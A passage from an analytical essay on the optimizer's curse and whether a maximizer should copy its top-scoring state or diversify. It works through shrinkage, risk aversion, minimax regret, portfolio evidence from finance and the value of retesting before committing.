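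GiveWell doesn't make a separate adjustment for the optimizer's curse. By 2019 it had looked for one and found nothing promising. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it already mostly addresses the problem by adjusting key inputs sceptically instead of taking data at face value. It says it doesn't always do this and plans to be more consistent.

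titotal isn't fully convinced, because GiveWell still seems to treat each programme in isolation and to ignore its own process of selecting among them. Dawid's argument mostly answers this criticism, provided that GiveWell shrinks every estimate by the right amount, and titotal also warns against adding a second discount on top of the deworming multiplier. titotal's other worry is harder to dismiss. Two programmes can remain unequally uncertain after the same scrutiny, and unless GiveWell shrinks the noisier estimate more, that programme will have an unfair advantage.

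### Evidence for a prior

The maximizer could learn how noisy its scores are by having two teams score every state independently. Both scores for a state reflect its true value but have different errors, so the correlation between the teams' scores is equal to α. In the hundred-state example, the estimated correlation would be about 0.5, typically between 0.42 and 0.58. This would distinguish the two explanations of a variance of 200, which imply correlations of 0.875 and 0.125. But it can't detect mistakes that both teams make. If they share a faulty theory of which computations produce pleasure, their common errors will look like real differences between states, and the estimate of α will be too high.

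The maximizer could also estimate α from simpler minds that already exist. It would score them quickly, study them thoroughly, and plot the thorough assessments against the quick scores. The slope of the line would estimate α. This would also catch errors that all the quick scores shared, provided the thorough assessments didn't repeat them. But the result may not apply to a very different mind. Christian Smith quotes John D. Cook's warning that a dose-response curve that is linear between 10 and 100 milligrams won't stay linear up to a kilogram.

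We can't learn much about the tails of the error distribution from either kind of evidence. A hundred comparisons can't show how errors that occur once in a billion designs are distributed, yet a search of ten billion designs would probably select a design with such an error. Knowing the physical limits might help more. If the maximizer knew that no state could be worth more than 120, it could be sure that a score of 10,000 was almost entirely error.

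When evidence is lacking, the maximizer can at least check how much its choice depends on the prior. Christian Smith recommends favouring options that look good under several models, and GiveWell plans to run sensitivity checks more routinely in its research. If the same state has the highest posterior mean under every reasonable prior, the maximizer can choose it without settling on one prior, although the forecast will still be uncertain.

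More accurate scores would also make the prior less important, and titotal's March simulations suggest they could greatly improve the choice. In the simulations, an evaluator with $100 million chooses one of thirty charities. If its errors have a standard deviation of 200 lives per million dollars, the charity it picks saves about 85 lives per million. Reducing the standard deviation to 50 raises this to about 181. The evaluator could therefore spend up to $53 million on achieving that reduction and still save as many lives with the remaining $47 million.

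## Whether the curse is a reason to diversify

The optimizer's curse can look like a reason not to copy a single state. The argument would go like this:

1. The winner's score is, on average, higher than its true value.
2. Copying the winner applies that error to every unit of resources.
3. So the maximizer should divide its resources among several states.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises compare the winner's actual yield with the maximizer's forecast, while the conclusion depends on how the winner compares with a spread allocation. In the hundred-state example, replication falls 17.7 per unit short of the raw forecast but still yields more on average than any spread allocation.

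If the error were reversed and every score were 20 points too low, the copies would turn out better than expected, but nobody would take that as a reason to concentrate resources that would be better spread out.

### The risk-neutral answer

Let mᵢ be the posterior mean of state i. The expected total value of an allocation is

x₁m₁ + x₂m₂ + … + xₙmₙ.

This is the sum from the start of the report with m in place of μ, so the same proof applies. The expected total can't exceed R times the largest posterior mean m, and a risk-neutral maximizer reaches that limit by giving everything to the state with that mean. Errors shared between states don't change this, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations at any correlation.

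Shrinkage therefore changes the forecast, and sometimes the winner, but the maximizer still copies one state.

Landsburg (1997) applied the same reasoning to charity in *Giving your all*, arguing that donors should give to only one cause, especially when their donations are small relative to its size. A small donation hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so the donor's problem is close to linear. A maximizer that controls a whole stock of resources can't assume its allocations are small, so its problem is linear only if we assume that every copy adds as much value as the first. Rejecting that assumption gives a reason to diversify, but that reason would hold even if every score were accurate.

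### Near-ties and exact ties

Suppose the maximizer gives a share w to the top state and the rest to the runner-up. Compared with going all-in, this costs

(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)

per unit in expectation. If the two posterior means are equal, the cost is zero and every split is equally good. A risk-neutral maximizer then has no reason to avoid spreading, and no reason to prefer it either.

Near-ties are common. In the hundred-state example, the top two states have posterior means of about 67.7 and 65.2 on average, so splitting equally between them lowers expected value by about 1.3 per unit, or 1.9%. In a search of ten billion states, the average gap shrinks to about 1.1, and an equal split lowers expected value by about 0.6%. Someone who values variety for its own sake even a little might gladly accept that loss.

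The EA Forum post *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* objects that, under the all-in rule, a slight change in the ranking moves the whole budget from one option to another. This does happen when options are nearly tied, but the expected value changes much less than the allocation does. If the posterior means are 68.0 and 67.9, and new evidence raises the second to 68.1, the maximizer should move all 1,000 units to the second option. Leaving them in place would lose 100 out of an expected 68,100.

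The post proposes giving each option a share equal to the probability that it is the best one. If two states have posterior means of 68 and 65 and independent remaining uncertainty, each with variance s² = 50, the first has about a 62% chance of being truly better and would get 62% of the resources. The expected value is then 66.9 per unit, compared with 68 from putting everything into the first state and 66.5 from an equal split. A commenter objected that a linear objective always has an all-in solution and asked where the nonlinearity came from. The author agreed that the method doesn't maximize anything and is hard to justify philosophically.

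### Adding risk aversion

The argument for spreading needs another premise, which is that the maximizer should accept a lower expected total in return for a more predictable one. Investors often reason this way. A simple version subtracts a penalty from the expected value in proportion to its variance. With two equally uncertain, independent states, the maximizer chooses w to make this as large as possible:

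wm₁ + (1 − w)m₂ − (λ/2)s²[w² + (1 − w)²].

Here λ measures risk aversion, and has nothing to do with the share of variance that Arbuzov calls λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(m₁ − m₂) − λs²(2w − 1) = 0,

so

w = 1/2 + (m₁ − m₂) / (2λs²).

If w is above 1, the maximizer puts everything into the top-scoring state. With m₁ = 68, m₂ = 65, s² = 50 and λ = 0.1, the second term is 3/10, so w = 0.8. The maximizer gives up 0.6 of expected value per unit and lowers the standard deviation from 7.07 to 5.83.

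It's hard to tell whether 0.1 is a lot of risk aversion. One way to judge is to ask what certain value per unit the maximizer would find as good as a coin flip between 50 and 100. (The figures use an exponential utility function, for which the variance penalty is exact when uncertainty is normal.)

| λ | Certain value as good as the coin flip | Share for the top state | Expected value | Standard deviation |
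|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 100% | 68.0 | 7.07 |
| 0.06 | 60.7 | 100% | 68.0 | 7.07 |
| 0.1 | 56.9 | 80% | 67.4 | 5.83 |
| 0.2 | 53.5 | 65% | 67.0 | 5.22 |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | 56% | 66.7 | 5.04 |

So a lead of only 3 points is enough to make a quite cautious maximizer, one that would swap the coin flip for a certain 61, put everything into the top state.

Shared errors make the case for spreading weaker still. If the remaining uncertainties have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

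w = 1/2 + (m₁ − m₂) / [2λs²(1 − ρ)].

At λ = 0.1, any correlation of 0.4 or more makes the maximizer put the whole stock into the top-scoring state again. A larger stock favors diversifying, because if aversion to variance in the total stays fixed, λ per unit grows with the stock. A maximizer with λ = 0.1 for 1,000 units would have λ = 1 for 10,000 units, and would split them 53 to 47.

These formulas do not include the overestimate. Suppose the raw scores were 86 and 80, which shrink to 68 and 65 in the hundred-state example. A maximizer that did not correct for the optimizer's curse would calculate a lead of 6 instead of 3. But it would also take each state's variance to be 100, the variance of the scoring errors, instead of 50. The ratio of lead to variance is the same, so with λ = 0.1 it would choose the same 80% share. When the scores are equally noisy and independent, shrinkage multiplies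 the lead and the variance by the same α, so the correction cancels out. The split comes from uncertainty about the states, which would exist even if the maximizer had scored only two of them and made no selection.

### Whether to be risk-averse about other people's welfare

People are usually entitled to turn down a favorable bet with their own savings. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that choices affecting other people are different, and that a donor choosing between uncertain ways of helping them should maximize expected welfare. On that view, the 80/20 split above gives up 600 of an expected 68,000 to make the outcome more predictable, and it is unclear who benefits from the predictability.

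The assumption that value adds up gives Snowden's position some support. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, follows the philosopher Bradley Monton in holding that the importance of one person's well-being doesn't depend on how many other people exist. If so, the billionth good life adds as much value as the first, and a maximizer can't justify caution by saying that further lives matter less. But Monton's point doesn't rule out the other reason Baker identifies for using a concave function (one that rises ever more slowly), which is that the chooser prefers safe prospects even though each addition counts fully.

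The best reason to doubt risk neutrality is that it can favor extreme long shots. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a choice between a guaranteed good future confined to the solar system and a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources, the gamble is vastly better, because the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. Most people would find that conclusion appalling. A ceiling on value avoids it, because no outcome could then be good enough to justify such odds.

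But a ceiling also hides differences that seem to matter. Baker gives an example involving two moral theories, and the same arithmetic applies to two states. One option has a 49% chance of producing 100,000 units of value, and the other has a 51% chance of producing 10,000. If the ceiling is low, both amounts are practically at the maximum, so the chooser takes the second option for its two extra percentage points of probability.

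The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows risk aversion without a ceiling. A chooser starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r(p) of its probability p instead of by p itself. Baker reports Buchak's example of r(p) = p², which makes a coin flip for 10 units or nothing worth 2.5 units instead of 5.

If the chance of reaching some level of value is p, its square, p², is the chance that two independent draws both reach it. This chooser therefore values any gamble at the average of the worse of two draws, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 0.56 standard deviations. For the states with posterior means of 68 and 65, the rule gives the top state 81%, almost the same share as λ = 0.1 does. If the lead were more than about 4 points, the rule would give the top state everything.

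So it isn't obviously irrational to want a safer total. But many people who spread their donations may instead want to reduce the risk that they themselves make no difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor, Mustafa, who believes that each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting his donation might lower the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%. They argue that this reasoning requires aversion to risk in the difference Mustafa makes, and that aversion to risk in the total value of the world doesn't support it.

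They show how the two can conflict with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world is worth 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, so the world is worth 10 or 20 + x. For any positive x, B *stochastically dominates* A, which means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. But someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A. If their utility is the square root of the difference they make, they choose A whenever x is less than 20. (The paper gives the limit as 2.5, but ½√(20 + x) only reaches √10 at x = 20.)

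The problem gets worse when several people reason this way. In another of the paper's examples, two agents can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves either none or four. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. Two agents who each want to limit their own risk will choose the safe option, save four lives between them and cause two small harms. If both gambled, they would still be certain to save four lives, and they would cause no harm. Likewise, if many civilisations each copied the state that looked best to them, and their errors were independent, the universe would already be diversified.

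### Value elsewhere in the universe

A maximizer with a concave view of total value has to count all the value there is, including whatever exists beyond its reach. Forethought uses this in *Beyond Existential Risk* to argue that a bounded view will often behave like a linear one. Let f be the concave function, B the value that exists anyway and W the amount the maximizer adds. If W is small compared with B, then

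f(B + W) ≈ f(B) + f′(B) × W,

which is linear in W. A curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

The background doesn't have to be very large for this to matter. Suppose the value of the universe is −1/T^5.8, where T is its total welfare, so that value rises towards a ceiling of zero as T grows. If the maximizer's 1,000 units are the only source of value, with an expected total of about 68,000, this function implies about as much risk aversion as λ = 0.1, and the best choice is an 80/20 split. If the rest of the universe holds another 68,000, λ falls to 0.05 and the best choice is to put all 1,000 units into one state. With ten times as much value elsewhere, λ is below 0.01.

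Uncertainty about the background has a similar effect, even for someone who doesn't accept expected value as a guide. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that if the background is uncertain enough, many gambles with a higher expected value stochastically dominate their alternatives, though they wouldn't in isolation. Suppose the value elsewhere is independent of the maximizer's choice and follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. If its standard deviation is at least about 23,600, or roughly a third of what the maximizer expects to produce, then putting everything into the state worth 68 gives a better chance of reaching any given total than any split with the state worth 65. A follower of Buchak's theory would then also put everything into the state worth 68, because the theory respects stochastic dominance. The result depends on the tails, and would fail with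 a normally distributed background, where extremely bad totals are too rare to swamp the maximizer's own risk.

One way to keep the case for diversifying is to put the ceiling on the difference the maximizer makes and ignore value elsewhere. This brings back the violations of stochastic dominance that Greaves and colleagues describe, which Forethought lists among the major problems with such views. Another way is to suppose that the universe contains little else of value. That may be true, but the case for diversifying would then depend on whether there are aliens.

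Forethought also doubts that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since it always seems possible to make a terrible future twice as bad by making it bigger. This could matter if some candidate states might contain suffering. Suppose there is a limit to the value of goods but not to the badness of bads, and the two count separately. Once the goods are close to their limit, almost the only goal left is to minimize expected suffering. That goal is linear again, so it favors copying the state with the least expected suffering per unit.

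### The Extremity of the Best

Picking the wrong state would matter much more if the best state were enormously better than the rest. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this possibility the *Extremity of the Best* and defines it by comparing two averages over the ways that future civilisations are likely to use resources. The first average covers uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. The second covers uses with positive value, except those at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The Extremity of the Best holds if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

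Suppose that one of ten candidate states is worth 1,000 per unit, the other nine are worth 1, and the maximizer has no idea which one is worth 1,000. Putting all its resources into one state gives it a 10% chance of 1,000 per unit and a 90% chance of 1, for an expected value of 100.9. Dividing them equally among the ten gives it 100.9 for certain. With k equally likely candidates, an equal split guarantees about 1/k of the maximum, while choosing a single state gives a 1/k chance of getting all of it.

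A risk-neutral maximizer is indifferent between the split and the gamble, but for anyone risk-averse the split is clearly better. If utility is the square root of value per unit, and nothing else in the universe has value, the split scores 10.0 and the gamble 4.1. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², the split is worth about a tenth of the maximum and the gamble about a hundredth. This is the most favorable case for diversifying, because the split reduces risk without lowering expected value.

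A little evidence breaks the tie. If the maximizer learns that one candidate has a 12% chance of being the best, rather than 10%, going all-in on it is worth 120.9 per unit, while the equal split is still worth 100.9, or 17% less. The Extremity of the Best therefore increases the loss from diversifying as soon as the maximizer knows anything about which candidate is best.

A thousandfold difference would also be hard to miss. If the maximizer scored states worth 1,000 and 1 with independent errors, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 1,050 for the worse state to score higher a quarter of the time. Ordinary measurement errors are unlikely to leave ten such candidates looking equally good, but disagreement about what is valuable might.

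*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example that makes the all-in gamble look less reckless. A robot can spend its time on a left-hand square or a right-hand one, with another square between them. It knows that only one of the two is valuable, and thinks the left slightly more likely. To maximize expected value, it should go left and stay there forever. Even someone who cares only about the right-hand square should endorse the robot's policy if they don't yet know which square it will favor. The policy gives them an even chance of getting all the robot's time, whereas alternating would waste some of that time crossing the middle square.

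Linearity is essential here too. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, even very mildly diminishing returns on time spent in each square are enough for the best policy to visit both squares infinitely often, because a long enough stay in one makes the other more attractive.

Forethought's evidence for the claim starts with people who describe a few experiences as incomparably better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

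A factor of two could be better evidence for a factor of a thousand than it seems. If intensity follows a power law, so that the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a), then the chance that the largest value is at least twice the second largest is 2^(−a). For this to be a half or more, a must be at most 1, which means an extremely heavy tail. The evidence has two weaknesses. It relies on people's ability to put a number on how much more intense one memory is than another, and it measures intensity per person rather than value per unit of resources.

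**Evidence against.** Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests pleasant feelings do too. If so, even very large inputs would produce only moderately better experiences. But this might hold only within one kind of experience, not between kinds. Forethought suggests that holding a newborn could be many times better than eating ice cream, although holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one.

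Attitudes to gambles also count against the claim. Forethought asks readers to compare a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with a gamble that offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If the best possible experience were over a thousand times better, the gamble would have the higher expected value, yet the guarantee seems preferable or at least no worse. Risk aversion could explain that, so a second version replaces the gamble with three certain days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. The guarantee still seems at least as good to Forethought. However, people may be unable to imagine what they are turning down, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make human joy as intense as it could be, and other minds might feel much more intense joy.

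Forethought rejects the popular argument that nearly all likely uses of resources are worthless because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are. Nearly all of those arrangements also aren't cars, but General Motors still makes cars. The same caution applies to a maximizer's shortlist, which won't contain many random arrangements because the search already selects for high scores.

The essay reaches no conclusion about the Extremity of the Best, and describes the question as even harder to settle if what matters is something other than pleasure. *No Easy Eutopia* seems to express more confidence that value per unit of resources has a fat tail, but its argument requires only the much weaker claim that few uses of resources achieve more than half the value of the best one. If that claim is true, a maximizer that chooses wrongly could lose half the available value, but the best state need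 not be a thousand times better than the others.

An agnostic maximizer might choose by comparing the states' expected values. Even a small probability that one state is worth a thousand times more than the rest can dominate that calculation. But Forethought points out that, by the same reasoning, a possible hundred-thousandfold difference gets more weight still, and a ten-billionfold one even more, unless their probabilities fall as fast as the stakes rise. A maximizer that followed this reasoning consistently would copy whichever state had the most extreme hypothesis in its favor.

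## Rules that spread resources or delay the commitment

Comparing expected values requires probabilities. A maximizer that doesn't trust its prior could instead list the best and worst values each state might have and look for an allocation that does reasonably well across that range. Some rules of this kind spread resources even when value is linear.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has applied it to doctors and governments choosing treatments for a population. The rule selects the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. It needs bounds on what each option could be worth, but no probabilities.

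Suppose one state is known to be worth a per unit and another is worth something between L and U, with a in between. Let δ be the share of resources that goes to the uncertain state. If that state turns out to be better than the known one, regret is largest when it is worth U, because every unit left in the known state then loses U − a. If it turns out to be worse, regret is largest when it is worth L. The two largest regrets, per unit of the whole stock, are

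(1 − δ)(U − a) and δ(a − L).

Raising δ lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of them is as small as possible when they are equal. Solving for δ gives

δ = (U − a) / (U − L).

With a = 60, L = 40 and U = 90, the uncertain state gets 30/50, or 60%. The maximizer can then lose at most 12 per unit, compared with 20 if it puts everything into the uncertain state and 30 if it puts everything into the known one.

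Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the appeal of splitting with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy.

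Manski (2023) shows in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* that minimax regret always splits resources between two options if either might be better. Diminishing returns only change the proportions. If value is the logarithm of the total, Manski's formula lowers the uncertain state's share from 60% to 50%. A risk-neutral maximizer with a prior instead puts everything into the state with the higher posterior mean. *Maximin*, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, puts everything into the known state, because its value of 60 is higher than the uncertain state's worst case of 40.

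A large fixed cost can make splitting not worthwhile. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008), the result holds only "absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations", such as a duty to treat everyone alike. In the example above, splitting reduces the largest possible regret from 20 to 12, so it is worthwhile only if running a second kind of state costs less than 8 per unit.

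### What the split depends on

The rule depends entirely on the bounds, which are often the hardest numbers to estimate. If the uncertain state might be worth 1,000 instead of 90, its share rises from 60% to 98%, however unlikely that value is. If it might be worth nothing, its share falls to 33%. A maximizer using expected values can give an extremely high value a very low probability, but one using minimax regret has to either rule that value out or let it dominate the decision.

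The optimizer's curse also affects the bounds. Suppose the winner of the hundred-state example scores 85.5, and the maximizer sets its bounds two error standard deviations either side of that score, at 65.5 and 105.5. If the alternative is a state known to be worth 60, the winner appears certain to be better, so it gets everything. But a winner with that score has about a 37% chance of being worth less than 65.5. Bounds two standard deviations either side of the posterior mean would be about 53.6 and 81.8 and would give the winner 77%, but calculating them requires the prior that the rule was meant to avoid.

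The split can also change when the maximizer adds an option that it won't use. Suppose the uncertain state is worth 90 if some theory is true and 40 if it is false. As before, it gets 60% and the known state gets 40%. Now add a third state, worth nothing if the theory is true and 70 if it is false:

| State | Value if the theory is true | Value if the theory is false | Share without the third state | Share with the third state |
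|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 60 | 40% | 60% |
| Uncertain | 90 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Third | 0 | 70 | – | 0% |

The third state gets nothing, but it raises the best available value from 60 to 70 if the theory is false. This adds 10 to the regret in that case, so the rule moves resources out of the uncertain state to compensate.

Herman Chernoff criticized minimax regret in 1954 for this kind of dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Manski replies that consistency across different lists of options has no value in itself, and that a choice should be judged by how well it performs. When minimax regret gives a unique answer, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. This defends the rule against the charge of choosing a plainly bad option, but it is less reassuring for a maximizer that has searched ten billion designs, because its allocation could depend on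 which rejected designs it kept on the list.

When there are more than two options, the rule doesn't always diversify either. Stoye (2007) shows in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* that it may assign everyone the same treatment. Suppose one state is worth 100 if a theory is true and nothing otherwise, a second is worth nothing if the theory is true and 100 otherwise, and a third is worth 80 either way. Copying only the third state limits regret to 20, and any other allocation risks more.

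Minimizing maximum regret doesn't always give a unique answer. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) consider a policy maker who could not tell which of two policies is better even with an unlimited sample. If the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many procedures achieve the smallest possible maximum regret, and they can lead to quite different choices from the same data. Maximin is no better here, because it keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

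### Robustness and equal shares

Ben-Haim suggests another response to the curse that needs no prior, called *info-gap robust-satisficing*. The maximizer sets a minimum acceptable value, q, and chooses the allocation that can withstand the largest errors while still reaching q. Suppose each state's true value could be as low as Vᵢ − hsᵢ, where sᵢ is the typical size of its error and h says how bad the errors are. An allocation with shares rᵢ reaches q as long as h is no larger than

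(r₁V₁ + … + rₙVₙ − q) / (r₁s₁ + … + rₙsₙ).

This is a weighted average of the individual states' ratios (Vᵢ − q)/sᵢ. No mixture can beat the state with the highest ratio, so the rule copies that state alone. Take the earlier states A (score 80, typical error 10) and B (score 90, typical error 20). If q is 55, A can withstand an error 2.5 times its typical size and B only 1.75 times, so the rule copies A. If q is above 70, it copies B.

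Spreading does not help here because the calculation allows every score to be as wrong as possible at the same time, as if the errors were perfectly correlated. Ben-Haim also gives a version that limits the combined size of the errors. If the errors are unrelated, its denominator is √(r₁²s₁² + … + rₙ²sₙ²), and with q at 55 the best allocation is 74% A and 26% B. So whether this kind of caution favors spreading depends on how wrong the scores can be at the same time.

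When h is very large, differences between the scores hardly matter, and for equally noisy states, the second version approaches equal shares. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a related result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. They found that if every option is highly and similarly uncertain, equal shares come close to maximizing the worst-case expected value.

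But equal shares ignore the scores. In the hundred-state example they yield 50 per unit instead of 67.7. They also depend on how the maximizer counts its options, because a design listed in ten slightly different versions gets ten shares. If the scores contain no information, equal shares lose nothing in expectation, but neither does copying any one state.

### The evidence from finance

Investors have tested the choice between optimizing and spreading with real data. Under Markowitz's approach, an investor estimates the assets' expected returns, variances and correlations, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. In 1989 Richard Michaud pointed out that this tends to maximize the effect of errors in the estimates, because it puts the most money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated and bets against those whose returns the investor has underestimated.

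*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets that both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula for the best portfolio gives a position of 635% of the investor's wealth in the first asset and a short position of 535% in the second. The investor would then forecast a return of about 14.4%, more than six percentage points above the 8% the portfolio earns on average, and its volatility would be about 26% instead of 20%.

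The published version of that paper, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), tests 14 portfolio models against equal shares on seven datasets of actual returns. The main test estimates each model's inputs from the previous ten years of monthly data, applies the resulting portfolio to the next month, and repeats this each month. None of the 14 models consistently beats equal shares.

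The 2006 draft measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. These are some of the monthly figures for Markowitz's basic method:

| Dataset | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized on past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
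| US portfolios sorted by company size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

An investor who knew the true averages and correlations could have done much better than equal shares, but one who had to estimate them did worse. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that with inputs typical of the US stock market, the basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The second figure is the source of a popular claim that investors will need 500 years of stock data before optimization pays. Collins quotes this claim from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*.

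The draft's Bayes–Stein portfolio, which shrinks estimated returns toward a common value, did only slightly better than the unshrunk version. It beat equal shares on just one of the six datasets with reported results, by a margin that could easily be chance. DeMiguel and colleagues explain that the method moved the estimates between about a third and two thirds of the way to the common value, which still left too much weight on the estimated returns. The best-performing portfolio didn't use expected returns. It minimized variance without short selling and had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares on four of the six datasets, though most of the differences were too small to be statistically convincing.

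The choice of datasets probably favored equal shares. Most of the assets were diversified portfolios, such as whole industries or national markets, so dividing money equally among them was already fairly safe. According to Hedge Fund Alpha, Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) argue that the results depend on how much the assets in a dataset differ in average return and risk. The draft itself says that optimization should win when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than equal shares.

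A maximizer choosing a state to copy differs from these investors in three ways. It can't put −535% of its resources into a state, so a small error can't produce an allocation that extreme. It may not care about variance, whereas a Sharpe ratio penalizes it. Its scores may also be much more informative than the investors' data. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5% and true average returns differ between assets by about 0.15 percentage points a month, ten years of data give an α of only about 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the hundred-state example.

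Even with scores that poor, a risk-neutral maximizer would not do better with equal shares. If the errors in the hundred-state example had a standard deviation of 30, α would be 0.1 and the winner would be worth about 57.9 on average, still well above the 50 from equal shares. So the finance results are good evidence that optimizing on raw estimates can go badly wrong and that shrinkage may not be enough to fix it, but they are weaker evidence for dividing resources among states.

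### Testing the winner again

Another response to unreliable scores is to get better ones before committing. As explained earlier, a second, independent score of the hundred-state winner is free of the selection effect and averages 67.7. (This assumes that the maximizer uses the new score whatever it turns out to be, instead of repeating the test until it likes the result.)

The new score also reduces the remaining uncertainty. The shrinkage formula applies again, with 50 as the prior variance and 100 as the error variance, so the variance after the second test is

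1 / (1/50 + 1/100) = 33.3.

The new posterior mean is two thirds of the old mean plus one third of the new score. If the new score were 55, the maximizer would lower its estimate from 67.7 to about 63.5.

A more accurate forecast doesn't increase the value the maximizer gets unless it changes the choice. The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing the result. Suppose the top two states have posterior means of 67.7 and 65.2. Before the test, the maximizer can predict that the winner's posterior mean will move by an amount with a standard deviation of √(50 − 33.3), or about 4.1. It has about a 27% chance of falling below 65.2, in which case the maximizer switches to the runner-up. The expected gain is

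4.08 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = 2.5/4.08,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal. This comes to about 0.67 per unit. Testing the runner-up as well raises the gain to about 1.3, even if the maximizer ignores the other 98 states. Testing all hundred again raises the winner's average true value from 67.7 to 70.5, a gain of about 2.7.

Replication makes testing more worthwhile, because testing a design takes the same resources however many copies the maximizer will make, while the benefit applies to every copy. A gain of 0.67 per unit adds up to 670 for a maximizer with 1,000 units and 670 million for one with a billion. A maximizer with a larger stock should therefore put more resources into testing before it copies anything. The gain can't exceed 7.3 per unit, the regret that perfect knowledge of the hundred states would eliminate.

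### Errors that survive retesting

Repeating a test averages out errors that vary between tests, but not errors that recur every time, such as those caused by a faulty theory of pleasure.

The table shows what happens in the hundred-state example if the maximizer scores every state several times and averages the results. In the middle columns every error is independent. In the last two, half of each error's variance comes from a part that recurs every time the maximizer tests that state:

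| Scores per state | Winner's true value, independent errors | Remaining variance | Winner's true value, half the variance recurs | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7 | 50.0 | 67.7 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 33.3 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 73.9 | 9.1 | 70.1 | 35.5 |
| Unlimited | 75.1 | 0 | 70.5 | 33.3 |

When errors recur across tests, an unlimited number of tests achieves only as much as one independent retest of every state. A maximizer should then look for a different way to measure value instead of repeating the same test.

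Retesting would also fail to remove an error common to every state, and the maximizer could detect that error only with a measurement that did not have the same error.

### Copying in stages

Retesting happens before any copying, but a maximizer can also learn from the copies themselves. Manski (2009) describes a version of x-pox in which people fall ill in two waves. If the agency gives each treatment to half of the first wave, it finds out which one works and can save everyone in the second. Even an agency that isn't cautious therefore has a reason to split the first wave between treatments.

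For longer sequences, Manski proposes applying minimax regret afresh in each period, using whatever people have learned by then. In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school under its current curriculum. A new summer programme might produce any average from 0 to 4, but its true average is 3.1. As results arrive, the bounds tighten and the rule adjusts the split:

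| Year | Bounds on the new programme | Share of pupils in it | Average grades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% | 3.10 |

By year 4 the district has put everyone in the better programme, so the spread was temporary. Manski likes this rule because it treats each year's pupils as well as possible by the minimax-regret standard and doesn't sacrifice them for later ones. As with minimax regret in general, its choices can depend on which options are listed. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that when decisions come in sequence, it is unclear whether regret should count opportunities the decision maker has already passed up.

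The need to learn which option is better justifies spreading resources only a little. Manski notes that when the groups are large, every split between two treatments provides the same information, so a 1% trial is as informative as a 40% one. Copies of a state are all alike, so a maximizer might need only a few copies of each state it wants to compare.

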